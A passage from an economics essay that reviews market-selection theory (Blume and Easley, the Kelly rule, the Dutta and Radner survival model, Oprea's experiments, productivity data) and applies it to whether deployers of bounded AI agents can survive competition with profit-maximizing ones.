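Prices cause the cycles. When firm 1 has more than the efficient share of capital, it makes too much x. Consumers have little use for more x without more y, so the price of x falls steeply. At a parameter of −1.49, a 10 percent rise in the output of x relative to y lowers its relative price by about 21 percent, so firm 1 would have earned more by producing less. It makes a loss and can buy fewer inputs, while firm 2 makes a large profit and buys more. In the next period there is too much y, and the reverse happens.

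At a parameter of −3, the efficient share for firm 1 is 53 percent. If the firm starts with 50 percent, its share under the paper's equations moves to 61 percent, then 39, then 84, then 36. Both owners foresee the losses, but they have nowhere else to put their savings. The first claim holds here, since every surviving firm maximizes profit. But an economist who predicted constant prices from that fact would be wrong in every period.

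### How inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones

In Example 5.1, production wastes nothing and only the mix of goods is wrong. Example 5.2 is worse because two of its four firms, firms 3 and 4, are inefficient. Firms 1 and 2 together could produce more from the same inputs. Splitting a unit of input between them in the right proportion yields as much x as firm 3 makes and about 30 percent more y, or as much x as firm 4 makes and 9 percent more y.

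Only firms 1 and 2 survive while the parameter is above −1.71. Cycles begin at that value, and as the parameter falls further, firm 4 enters at −1.778, firm 2 disappears at −5.243, and firm 3 enters at −6.284. Below about −7.64, only the two inefficient firms remain.

The model's equations show how this happens. At a parameter of −8, once firms 3 and 4 hold nearly all the capital, the market alternates between a period when x is cheap and one when y is cheap. Each firm's share of the capital then changes as follows.

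| Firm | x per unit of input | y per unit of input | When x is cheap | When y is cheap | Over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | × 0.49 | × 2.01 | × 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | × 1.81 | × 0.31 | × 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | × 0.55 | × 1.82 | × 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | × 1.35 | × 0.74 | × 1.00 |

Firms 1 and 2 are more specialized, so the price swings affect them more. A firm that loses half its capital must then double its remaining capital to recover, and firm 1 falls just short of that in every cycle. Firms 3 and 4 waste inputs, but they make more of whichever good their efficient counterpart neglects, so their bad periods are less severe.

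None of this contradicts Theorem 3.1, because neither efficient firm does at least as well as firm 3 or firm 4 in every period. Blume and Easley note that if firms 1 and 2 merged, one owner could divide the capital sensibly between the two technologies, and firms 3 and 4 would vanish. Without a merger, even an entrepreneur with a better technology can fail. In their simulations, one who brings firm 1's technology into a market that contains only firms 3 and 4 loses everything, even after starting with a third of the capital.

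The result shows what can happen, but only under extreme conditions. At −7.64, a 10 percent rise in the relative output of x cuts its relative price by more than half. Few pairs of products have relative prices that sensitive to output, and real firms can hold back cash or change what they make when a price collapses. A bounded agent that kept its deployer in a balanced mix of work could outlast more efficient specialists this way, but only where prices swing violently.

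Pablo Beker's later paper *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?* (2004) showed that, other things equal, entrepreneurs with inefficient technologies can drive out those with efficient ones when markets are incomplete. His *Retained earnings dynamic, internal promotions and Walrasian equilibrium* (2008) studied firms that pay for everything out of retained earnings and aim to maximize the discounted sum of their assets. If these firms sell in a competitive market, competition eventually drives profits to zero, and the textbook model does describe the long run well. Both results seem to support Koopmans's advice to model the process, since the outcome depends on details that the assumption of maximization leaves out.

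### When outsiders supply the capital

To see how outside money changes the result, Blume and Easley added a loan market and let capitalists invest in any firm. If every investor forecasts correctly, no one funds a non-maximizing firm, and the market reaches the textbook outcome at once. This outcome is consistent with the hypothesis, but competition did not eliminate any firms, because the non-maximizing firms never opened.

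Selection becomes possible only when some investors hold wrong beliefs. These investors may fund a non-maximizing firm, which lasts as long as they have money and keep those beliefs. Which firms survive therefore depends on which investors survive.

Example 6.1 shows that sensible investors need not win. An efficient economy would put about 53 percent of its capital into one technology and the rest into a second. A third technology is a wasteful copy of the second and makes 80 percent as much. One investor always puts 87.5 percent into the first technology and the rest into the third. The other investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. At those prices the first two technologies pay equally well, so this investor will accept any split between them. Blume and Easley picked a rule for the split that often leaves the first technology short of capital. It then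 earns more than the second, and the mistaken investor, who has most of their money in it, does well by accident.

Unless the sensible investor begins with more than 99.94 percent of all wealth, the investor's share ends up moving between roughly 38 and 71 percent, and the wasteful firm stays open indefinitely. This result depends on the chosen rule, and Blume and Easley note that other rules of the same form lead to the efficient outcome from any starting point.

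An investor who forecast correctly even when others made mistakes would do better. In Blume and Easley's Example 6.2, such an investor gradually drives out one who backs only non-maximizing firms. But the accurate investor has to predict and offset everything the mistaken investors do, and Blume and Easley doubt that anyone could have such foresight.

### Which investors survive

Economists have studied this question mostly in financial markets, without firms. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among investors who have the same discount factor and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. This was stronger than Blume and Easley's 1992 result, which favored a particular investment rule rather than accuracy. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended Sandroni's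 conclusion to any economy with limited total resources and complete markets, in which people can buy a contract for every possible future event.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), their survey, shows the mechanism with a small example. Suppose an industry has a good year 60 percent of the time, and investors can buy contracts that pay $1 after a good year or $1 after a bad one. Ana correctly believes that the chance of a good year is 60 percent, while Ben believes it is 50 percent. They start with equal wealth, and each divides it between the two contracts in proportion to their beliefs. The price of the good-year contract is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, or 55 cents. Ana's share of the wealth rises to 54.5 percent after a good year and falls to 44.4 percent after a bad one. Good years are common enough for her to come out ahead over time,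 and the price moves toward 60 cents. The wealth shares change exactly as a statistician's confidence in two competing theories would under Bayes's rule.

Patience matters here too. The survey gives each investor a survival index:

index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

In this formula, p is the true probability of each event, q is the investor's estimate, and the sum runs over all the events. The sum is zero if the estimates are correct and positive otherwise. Investors whose index is below the highest in the market vanish. Ben's error lowers his index by 0.020. If he and Ana are equally patient, the error eliminates him, though his wealth typically takes about 114 years to fall to a tenth of hers. But if Ana's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Ben then takes over the market despite his error, and the price settles at 50 cents.

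Learning may not rescue an investor who starts out wrong. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compared learning methods by their regret, the amount by which an investor's accumulated growth falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An investor survives only if this shortfall stays within a constant of every competitor's. A learner whose average yearly shortfall goes to zero can therefore still vanish when competing with a Bayesian whose finite list of theories includes the true one. But if every theory on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses to a more flexible learner.

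*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment with AI traders that gave the predicted result. The agent with the clearest information finished with at least 99.9 percent of the wealth in all five runs of a live market.

Without complete markets, accurate investors may lose. The 2008 survey gives an example in which two investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money. One of them knows this, and the other believes that the asset triples it. They have the same discount factor, but the optimist expects a higher return and so saves more. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth drops from 50 percent in the first period to 40 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the tenth. The accurate investor has no way to bet that the asset won't triple, and could have taken the optimist's money if there had been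 a contract for that event. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived.

In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) note that selection for correct beliefs can also fail when consumption grows too quickly or when investors' beliefs are correlated with their discount factors. On growth, *Market Selection* confirms that accurate forecasters win if either total resources or investors' relative risk aversion is bounded, and finds that the result does not extend much beyond these cases.

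### Investors behind AI deployers

An AI company that runs for years on outside capital is closer to these models of investors than to the model of retained earnings. Its backers may keep funding it because they expect profits later, care about something besides profit, or are mistaken.

Suppose a deployer of bounded agents has $50 million in capital and earns 6 percent a year, while a rival with maximizing agents earns 10 percent. Both reinvest everything. For the first deployer to keep up, its backers must add 4 percent of its capital each year, which is $2 million in the first year and, as both firms grow, about $4.7 million in the tenth. If the backers also have $1 billion invested elsewhere at 10 percent, the contribution stays at 0.2 percent of that investment, and they can make it indefinitely. If the deployer is nearly all they own, they must give up about 4 percent of their wealth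 each year, which only quite patient people would do.

Patience alone does not favor bounded agents, though. In the retained-earnings model, the patient owner cannot move money out of the less profitable firm. A patient investor who can, and who cares only about money, will back the maximizing deployer and grow even faster. So the patient investors must want bounded agents for some reason other than profit. This is plausible, since people who worry about the distant consequences of AI may also put unusual weight on the future, but equally patient people may be eager to build maximizing agents.

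Mistaken investors can have as large an effect. Suppose the rival's maximizing agents cost $110 per task, including the cost of errors, and its backers expect that to fall to $80. They let it charge $100 to win customers. The bounded deployer's cost is $102, so it loses $2 per task at that price even though it is more efficient. If it has cash for three years and the rival's backers stay optimistic for five, the less efficient firm survives. Investors who see the mistake can't easily profit from it, because a private company has no publicly traded shares to sell short. They could lend to the bounded deployer instead, but they would have to guess how long the rival's backers will keep funding it.

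Backers can also make the opposite error and overestimate what customers will pay for cautious agents. In both cases, market shares reflect investors' beliefs as well as the agents' earnings. Optimism and patience may also go together in AI, since someone who expects enormous profits in twenty years has to be willing to wait for them. With that kind of correlation, even complete markets can fail to select for accurate investors.

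## Why the most profitable firm may not survive

The retained-earnings model of Blume and Easley has no uncertainty, so an owner always knows how much an investment will bring in. When returns are uncertain, a firm can choose the action with the highest expected profit in every period and still grow more slowly than a more cautious rival, or go bankrupt.

### Expected growth and typical growth

Suppose a firm puts all its capital each period into a project that is equally likely to double it or lose 60 percent of it. The firm's expected growth is 20 percent a period, but a good period and a bad one together multiply its capital by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks if it has equal numbers of each. A rival that puts only half its capital into the same project each period gains 50 percent or loses 30 percent. Its expected growth is only 10 percent, but a good period and a bad one together multiply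 its capital by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, so it grows if it has equal numbers of each.

Economists measure typical growth by the average logarithm of the growth factor, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. This average is about −0.11 for the bold firm and +0.02 for the cautious one. After ten good periods and ten bad ones, the bold firm has 11 percent of its starting capital and the cautious firm has 163 percent. If the two firms' good and bad periods coincide, the bold firm typically falls to a tenth of its rival's size in about 17 periods.

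A few very lucky runs account for most of the bold firm's expected growth. Its expected capital after 20 periods is 38 times its starting capital, but it has a 75 percent chance of ending with less than it started with.

Bold firms can still do well as a group if their gambles are independent. After ten periods, a thousand such firms will together have about six times their original capital, although the median firm will have lost two-thirds of its money. A thousand cautious firms would have only 2.6 times their original capital. The bold firms' lead can last a long time but not forever, because no finite group contains enough lucky firms to keep up the average indefinitely. If all thousand bold firms gamble on the same event, they shrink together. Firms that rent the same AI model are probably more likely to lose money at the same time than firms whose employees make unrelated mistakes.

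### The Kelly rule

Staking half is better than staking everything, but it isn't the best choice. If the firm stakes a fraction f of its capital, its typical growth is

½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.6f)

The expected log growth rate of a firm's wealth depends on f, the share of its wealth that it stakes each period. The rate is highest when f is one-third, at about 0.032 per period, and negative when f is above two-thirds. A firm that maximizes expected profit would stake everything, because each extra dollar staked earns an expected profit of 20 cents.

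Choosing the fraction with the highest typical growth is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips through an unreliable communication channel. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. In practice, the gambler stakes the same fraction of the current bankroll each time and keeps the rest in reserve (Tijms, 2024).

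Kelly's gambler faces odds that someone else has set, whereas prices in a market depend on what everyone buys. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that a market still selects investment rules by the expected growth rate of their share of wealth. Suppose that a contract paying $1 after event i costs πᵢ, that the event has probability pᵢ, and that an investor puts a fraction αᵢ of their savings into it. If the event happens, the savings grow by a factor of αᵢ/πᵢ, so typical growth is

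Σ pᵢ ln αᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln πᵢ

The investor controls only the first sum, which is highest when each αᵢ equals pᵢ. The best rule is therefore to divide savings in proportion to the true probabilities, whatever the prices, as Ana did in the earlier example. If no one else's rule performs equally well, an investor who does this and saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else eventually owns everything.

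A rational investor can lose to an irrational one in this setting. Suppose contracts on a good year and a bad year cost 50 cents each, and the true chance of a good year is 60 percent. An investor who knows this but dislikes risk might put 55 percent of their savings into the good-year contract, and their savings would typically grow by 1.5 percent. Another investor wrongly believes the chance is 58 percent and follows the Kelly rule, so they put in 58 percent, and their savings typically grow by 1.9 percent. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the mistaken investor eventually holds nearly all the wealth. Later results favor accurate investors whatever their attitude to risk, but those results assume that investors also choose how much to save.

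### When overconfidence helps

Too much caution can also be a disadvantage. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) studied traders who misjudge how variable returns are. If these traders don't affect prices, they can earn higher expected returns than equally risk-averse rational investors. They can also come to hold most of the wealth with probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and spend more.

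Suppose a stock returns on average 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Investors who hold only the stock add 2 points a year to the typical growth of their wealth, the most that any holding of the stock can add. An investor who knows these figures but strongly dislikes risk might hold a quarter of their wealth in the stock and gain 0.9 points. If the same investor thought the variance was half its true size, they would hold half their wealth in the stock and gain 1.5 points. But if they thought the variance was an eighth of its true size, they would borrow to hold twice their wealth in the stock and gain nothing.

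Blume and Easley object that these prices come from outside the model. If mistaken traders came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes and rational traders might profit from them. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) let prices adjust in a market with one rational trader and one who misjudges the growth of the economy. Pessimists and extreme optimists disappear, but a moderate optimist drives out the rational trader.

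The cutoff depends on how averse to risk the traders are. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and a volatility of 18 percent, the optimist wins if he overestimates yearly growth by up to about 6.5 percentage points. With a relative risk aversion of 1, the rational trader is already following the Kelly rule, so every mistaken trader loses. The traders in this model consume only at the end. Kogan and colleagues note that rational traders have the advantage in other models where traders also consume along the way.

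The same can happen to firms. If a firm in the first example staked only 5 percent of its capital, it would typically grow by 0.9 percent and lose to a rival that staked half and grew by 2.4 percent. Similarly, a deployer that limits its agent very tightly could lose to one that overestimates its own agent's reliability.

### A ceiling on reserves

The firms in these examples never go bankrupt, because they lose only a fraction of their capital. Real firms owe wages and debts that don't shrink when their capital does. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm that closes when its money runs out.

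1. The firm begins with a reserve of cash. Its yearly earnings vary at random, with a mean m above zero and a variance s.
2. The owner can take money out at any time, and whatever remains is added to the reserve.
3. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm fails and never reopens.
4. The owner maximizes the expected sum of all withdrawals, discounted at the market rate of interest.

The result depends on defining profit as withdrawals. An owner who maximized discounted earnings instead would never withdraw anything, because withdrawals bring failure closer without adding to earnings. The firm would have the best possible chance of survival, but its investors would never be paid. Dutta and Radner note that Nelson and Winter used "profit" to mean earnings, and that a fully rational version of their model would select profit maximizers.

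An owner who wants withdrawals must choose between leaving a dollar in the firm as insurance against a run of losses and taking it out to use now. The insurance is worth a lot when the reserve is nearly empty and less as the reserve grows. At some ceiling, an extra dollar is worth as much inside the firm as outside it, and the owner withdraws everything above that ceiling.

However well the firm does, its reserve can't exceed the ceiling, so it is certain to fail eventually. Each time the reserve falls below the ceiling, the firm has some chance of losing everything before it recovers. If that chance were 1 percent, the firm would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred such falls and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving a thousand.

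A firm that pays out a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings, can build up its reserve without limit. If it starts with a reserve of y, its chance of never failing is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

The table applies the model to a firm that starts with $5 million and earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The interest rate is 5 percent.

| What the owner takes out | Chance of surviving forever | Value of the withdrawals |
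|---|---|---|
| Everything above $8.4 million | 0% | $16.4 million |
| $0.9 million a year | 22% | $10.9 million |
| $0.5 million a year | 71% | $8.0 million |
| Nothing | 92% | $0 |

Here, a 71 percent chance of surviving forever costs the owner about half the value of the firm. Dutta and Radner also describe a policy that costs outside investors nothing. The entrepreneur uses the money that a profit maximizer would withdraw to pay investors the market return, and leaves the rest, which is the entrepreneur's own share, in the firm as extra insurance against failure. This works only if the firm's project can earn more than investors require.

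### How long certain failure takes

For a firm that starts at its ceiling b, the average time to failure in this model is

(s/2m²)(e^(2mb/s) − 1) − b/m

If earnings have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, in millions of dollars, a firm with a ceiling of 5 lasts about 17 years on average, and one with a ceiling of 10 lasts about 285 years. Very few owners would care that a firm is certain to fail if it is expected to last 285 years.

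The ceiling owners choose depends partly on the interest rate. In this example, the best ceiling is $10 million at a rate of about 3.4 percent and $5 million at about 12.5 percent. Impatient owners therefore choose lower ceilings, and their firms fail much sooner. New firms are also more fragile than the averages suggest. A firm that starts with $1 million and has a ceiling of $10 million lasts 116 years on average, but about 60 percent of such firms fail before they reach the ceiling.

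Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter every year. The number of firms that will never fail grows without limit, while the number of profit maximizers levels off at the number entering each year times their average life. The fraction of firms that maximize profit therefore goes to zero, though this can take a very long time. If ten maximizers start each year at a ceiling of 5, about 174 exist at any time in the long run. If one firm that will never fail also enters each year, those firms take 174 years to match that number. With a ceiling of 10, they take about 2,850 years.

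Counting firms can also give a misleading picture of market share. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. The firms in the 1999 model compete only for investors, not for customers. From preliminary work, Dutta and Radner tentatively concluded that competition for customers guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximizers.

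Bankruptcy is final in the model, but a real firm may be able to raise new money. Dutta and Radner argue that refinancing changes little if it gets more expensive with each crisis, because the owner will eventually prefer to sell the assets. If it stays cheap, a profit maximizer can keep refinancing and survive forever. A firm that hoards cash also risks being taken over by someone who wants the money.

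### If anyone could copy the best firm

The market selection argument holds in one case that Dutta and Radner identify, where anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors can then always find another copy that pays them the highest possible return, so they won't fund an entrepreneur who offers less, and non-maximizing firms never open. The maximizers still fail eventually, but other maximizers replace them.

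The argument fails if there is any delay in copying, however short. Until rivals catch up, an entrepreneur with the best technology earns more than investors require and can spend the difference on something other than profit. But a short delay leaves little to spend. If a deployer's method saves $1.2 million a year, the deployer has about $100,000 for other aims if rivals take a month to copy it, and $1.2 million if they take a year.

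AI software comes closer to this exception than most technologies because copying a model takes almost no time. A business that is little more than a rented model and a prompt may come very close. But the exception requires copying the whole firm, including its customer records, its licenses and the people who supervise its agents. Copying without limit also requires enough computer chips to run all the copies. AI probably reduces how much profit most deployers can give up and still survive, but not to zero.

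If every firm copied the same best agent, they would all be exposed to the same failures. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) models entrepreneurs who choose between two technologies each period. One is more likely to succeed, so all the rational entrepreneurs choose it, and the first time it fails they all go out of business. Less rational entrepreneurs pick at random, so each is more likely to fail in any given period, but some always happen to pick the technology that succeeds.

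This result depends on having infinitely many entrepreneurs. Suppose that the better technology succeeds 99 percent of the time and that a thousand entrepreneurs each choose it 90 percent of the time. The rational group has an even chance of lasting 69 periods. If the better technology succeeds throughout those periods, on average fewer than one of the thousand will be left, because each will probably have picked the wrong technology at some point. Kuhle's point about shared risk is more convincing than the prediction that irrational firms will outlast rational ones.

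### People hoard cash when failure is likely

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had people run the Dutta and Radner firm in a laboratory. Each participant began a round with 40 units of cash in an account and set a ceiling on the balance. The balance then moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up, and the computer withdrew anything above the ceiling. If the balance fell to zero, the account stayed bankrupt for the rest of the round. The round ended at a random moment, and participants earned money only from the withdrawals, losing any cash still in the account.

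In both main versions of the game, the most profitable ceiling was 7, which meant taking out 33 of the 40 units immediately. In one version, this policy also gave a high chance of survival, and participants moved decisively toward it. In the other, only 15 percent of accounts survived at that ceiling, and participants kept too much cash in the account even as they gained experience.

Oprea's supplement to the paper (2014) reports further tests. In one, the best ceiling was about 11, and a third of accounts survived at that ceiling. Some people ran one account and others ran four at once, which gave them an 80 percent chance of keeping at least one at the best ceiling. Late in the session, the median ceiling was still 24.5 for people with one account and 23 for people with four. In another set of tests, with 130 participants, people with good odds of survival ended up near the best ceiling,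 whether it was 11 or 22. People with poor odds set similar ceilings in both cases, well above the best one.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this behavior. Cash in the account could be lost, so a risk-averse participant would have withdrawn it sooner. Oprea concludes that people mistakenly treat survival as if it were earnings. Participants also changed their ceilings after going bankrupt, beyond what their withdrawals alone would explain.

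Dutta and Radner's conclusion requires that some owners give up profit to survive, and the experiment suggests such owners are common. But its participants played for small sums and did not have to attract investors, who might refuse to fund an owner who hoards that much cash.

### Which limits on an agent help a firm survive

In the Dutta and Radner model, a firm maximizes its chance of survival by paying out nothing and choosing the highest available ratio of mean earnings to variance. A limit on an agent that reduces mean earnings by a larger proportion than variance therefore makes failure more likely. So these models do not imply that firms deploying bounded agents will outlast others because they are more cautious.

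The earlier firm, with mean earnings of $1 million, a variance of 4 and a ceiling of $5 million, lasts 17 years on average. If its agent brings in $3 million a year and rent and wages cost $2 million, a limit that makes the agent do 10 percent less work of the same kind cuts mean earnings to $0.7 million and the variance to 3.6. The firm then lasts about 15 years. A different limit might also cost $0.3 million a year but halve the original variance, to 2, by stopping the agent from taking the riskiest jobs. With that limit, the firm lasts about 58 years.

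The model assumes losses come in many small steps, but an AI agent might cause one very large loss. Suppose a firm with a ceiling of $10 million also faces a 2 percent chance each year of a mistake that costs $15 million. Its average life falls from 285 years to about 43, because even a full reserve can't cover the loss. If requiring a person to approve large transactions prevented that mistake but reduced average earnings by 10 percent, the firm would last about 209 years on average.

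A satisficer's threshold doesn't necessarily protect a firm from ruin, because the first acceptable action may still carry that risk. A quantilizer's limit on expected hidden harm improves its deployer's chance of survival only if the deployer would otherwise have borne the harm. If the agent's mistakes hurt customers or strangers and nobody makes the deployer pay, preventing those mistakes doesn't protect the deployer's reserves.

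A profit-maximizing owner will also give up some profit to avoid ruin, because ruin ends all future withdrawals. Dutta and Radner show that when such an owner can choose among levels of risk, the choice depends on the size of the reserve. When the reserve is nearly empty, the owner picks the highest ratio of mean to variance, as someone who cared only about survival would. When the reserve is at its ceiling, the owner picks the highest mean, whatever the variance.

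A deployer run this way would tighten the limits on its agent after a series of losses and loosen them when it had plenty of cash. The Nelson and Winter model predicts the opposite, so comparing permission settings with earlier profits could also help show which model describes deployers better.

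## How fast and how reliably markets remove weaker firms

Most of the results so far describe where a market ends up, and in several of the examples it took a century or more to reach that point. The case against bounded agents also depends on selection working faster than luck and changing conditions can undo it. The share equation shows how long displacement should take, and economists have measured how strongly real firms' growth depends on their efficiency.

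### Growth gaps and luck

Suppose two firms split a market evenly and one grows faster by g a year. After t years the faster firm is e^(gt) times as large as the other. The weaker firm is down to 5 percent of the market when its rival is 19 times its size, which takes

t = ln 19 / g

If the weaker firm starts with half the market and its growth rate is 2 percentage points a year below its rival's, its share takes about 147 years to fall to 5 percent (the logarithm of 19, about 2.94, divided by 0.02). If it starts with 90 percent, because the better method arrived late, the fall takes about 257 years.

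The difference in growth depends on how much capital a firm needs. Suppose that limits on an AI agent cost the firm using it 1 percent of its revenue, and that the firm reinvests all its profit. If its yearly revenue is twice its capital, it grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly. If its revenue is 20 times its capital, the difference is 20 points, though a lack of customers rather than a lack of capital probably limits such a firm's growth.

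Firms also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to their agents, such as the loss of a large customer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly difference in growth between the two firms, and suppose each year's luck is independent of the last. After t years, the better firm's expected lead is gt, while the typical effect of luck is σ√t. The lead stands two standard deviations clear of chance when

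t = (2σ/g)²

The table uses a σ of 20 points.

| Growth gap | Time for the weaker firm to fall from 50% to 5% | Time for the gap to stand clear of luck | Chance that the weaker firm is ahead after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 147 years | 400 years | 41% |
| 20 points | 15 years | 4 years | 1.3% |
| 100 points | 3 years | 2 months | almost none |

Twenty points is probably too low. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found that the standard deviation of firms' growth rates within an industry averages about 20 percent in France and 40 percent in the UK. If two firms' luck is independent, the difference between their growth rates varies √2 times as much, so a 2-point gap would take 800 years to distinguish from luck in France and 3,200 in the UK. Some of that variation comes from lasting differences between firms. Counting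 only the variation that the study's statistical model left unexplained reduces the times to roughly 470 and 1,900 years.

Luck has much less effect on a practice that many firms share. If 100 equally large deployers use bounded agents, another 100 use maximizing agents, and their luck is independent, most of that luck averages out. With a σ of 20 points, the 400 years fall to 4. Displacement still takes 147 years, because averaging reduces the noise without widening the gap. So luck can save individual firms but probably not a practice, unless the market has only a few large deployers or the deployers share the same luck, as they might if they all rent one model.

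### Productivity gaps that last

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which they would not if selection were quick. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These industries are narrowly defined, so the gap doesn't come from comparing plants that make very different products. In China and India, the same ratio is over five to one.

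Measurement may account for part of the differences in productivity. Productivity in these studies is the output that measured inputs can't explain, so it includes unrecorded differences in the skill of workers or the quality of materials. Most studies also measure output by revenue, which makes a plant with a local monopoly look efficient because it charges more. But correcting for prices makes the differences larger, because efficient plants tend to charge lower prices.

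Syverson describes productivity differences between plants as persistent, since 60 to 80 percent of a plant's lead typically remains a year later. Leads that fade at this rate are short-lived compared with the displacement times in the table, though persistent by the standards of a business cycle. Suppose a productivity lead gives a firm a growth gap of 20 points this year, and the gap shrinks by a fifth each year. The yearly gaps of 20, 16, 12.8 and so on add up to 100 points, so a rival that starts with half of a two-firm market falls to 27 percent and stays there. If the gap shrinks by two-fifths a year, the rival keeps 38 percent.

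If the stronger firm's lead in growth shrinks slowly enough, the weaker firm can still disappear eventually. Easley and colleagues show that an investor who keeps making the same errors loses wealth exponentially relative to a better one, while an investor who learns more slowly than the other can lose it at the slower rate of a power of time. If the gap in growth rates is 20 percentage points in the first year, 10 in the second, 6.7 in the third and so on, the weaker firm still has 26 percent of the market after a century.

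The limits on an AI agent could cost the deployer the same amount every year for as long as it keeps them, so their effect may not fade the way an ordinary productivity gap does. But the deployer's other advantages and disadvantages will keep changing, and these are often far larger than the cost of the limits.

Efficient plants survive more often, a finding Syverson calls robust across countries, periods and industries. But survival depends on profit, which depends on prices as well as efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. They found that efficiency and demand have separate effects on survival. Earlier studies had mixed these effects together by measuring output in revenue.

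For example, one bakery might make 120 loaves and sell them at $1 each, while another makes 100 from the same inputs and sells them at $1.30. The second bakery is less efficient but takes in $10 more. Similarly, a deployer whose bounded agent completes fewer tasks could survive if customers paid more for each task.

### Growth barely follows productivity

Dosi and colleagues tested whether more productive firms grow faster, using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US, mostly from 2000 to 2007.

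The study first split each industry's productivity growth into improvement inside firms and the movement of workers from less productive firms to more productive ones. Almost all the growth came from improvement inside firms. In the median industry, movement between firms accounted for 10 percent of the growth in France, 9 percent in the US and 6 percent in the UK, and its contribution in Germany was slightly negative.

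A productive firm may gain sales without hiring anyone, so the researchers also compared each firm's sales growth with its productivity. In the median industry, productivity explained between 14 percent (UK) and 19 percent (France) of the variance in sales growth. Nearly all of that came from changes in a firm's productivity rather than from its level.

In the median estimates, a firm that becomes 10 percent more productive grows about 2 percentage points faster that year. The next year, an opposite effect of roughly equal size returns its growth to the earlier rate. This is a serious problem for the share equation, in which a lasting advantage produces faster growth every year. If the same held for AI deployers, a limit that permanently lowered productivity by 10 percent would leave a deployer about 2 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would not widen after that.

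The estimates are correlations. Dosi and colleagues point out that a surge in orders can raise both sales and output per worker in the same year, which would make the link between them look stronger than it is. More importantly, the data don't distinguish a firm that closed from one whose records are missing, so the study can't measure selection by failure.

The industry categories may also be too broad. The researchers suggest that a small Fiat doesn't compete with a Ferrari, so comparing their makers' productivity is a poor way to predict which will take customers from the other. If so, competition among close rivals may be stricter than the averages indicate. Competition does seem somewhat stricter among small firms, at least in the UK and the US. The movement of workers between firms accounted for a larger share of small firms' contribution to productivity growth than of large firms'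 in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones.

Profit may be a better measure than productivity, because the share equation is based on profit. *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), an earlier study of Italian and French firms, examined both. More efficient firms were persistently more profitable, but growth had little or no relationship with either efficiency or profit. Selection therefore failed at the link between profit and growth, which Winter had doubted in 1964.

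Economists disagree about how to summarize this literature. *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) cites a 2001 study by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan among those that give selection only a residual role in productivity growth. Syverson cites the same study for the "substantial role" of shifts toward more productive plants. Syverson's description includes the opening and closing of plants, which Dosi and colleagues couldn't measure. The most reasonable reading is that markets remove very inefficient firms fairly often but do little to separate a good firm from a slightly better one. Bounding an agent could make a firm very inefficient or only slightly worse than its rivals.

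### Slow selection among investors

Selection should be faster in financial markets, because money moves between investors with every trade. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually vanish, but Yan found the process "excessively slow" with realistic numbers.

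The survival index from Blume and Easley's survey shows why. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an investor overestimates its average by half a point. If investors are equally patient and divide their money by the Kelly rule, this mistake lowers the investor's index by ½(0.5/3)², or about 0.014. The investor's wealth then typically takes about 166 years to fall to a tenth of an accurate investor's. A discount factor 1.4 percent higher would cancel the disadvantage, which fits Yan's finding that slight differences in preferences can let a mistaken investor dominate.

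*Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) finds that selection is much faster when investors can trade many assets, because each additional asset is another chance to misjudge returns. In the paper's calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of their wealth in about 25 years. In the example above, ten independent bets of the same kind would cut the 166 years to 17. An AI agent that makes the same small error in many separate lines of business is closer to this case than to Yan's.

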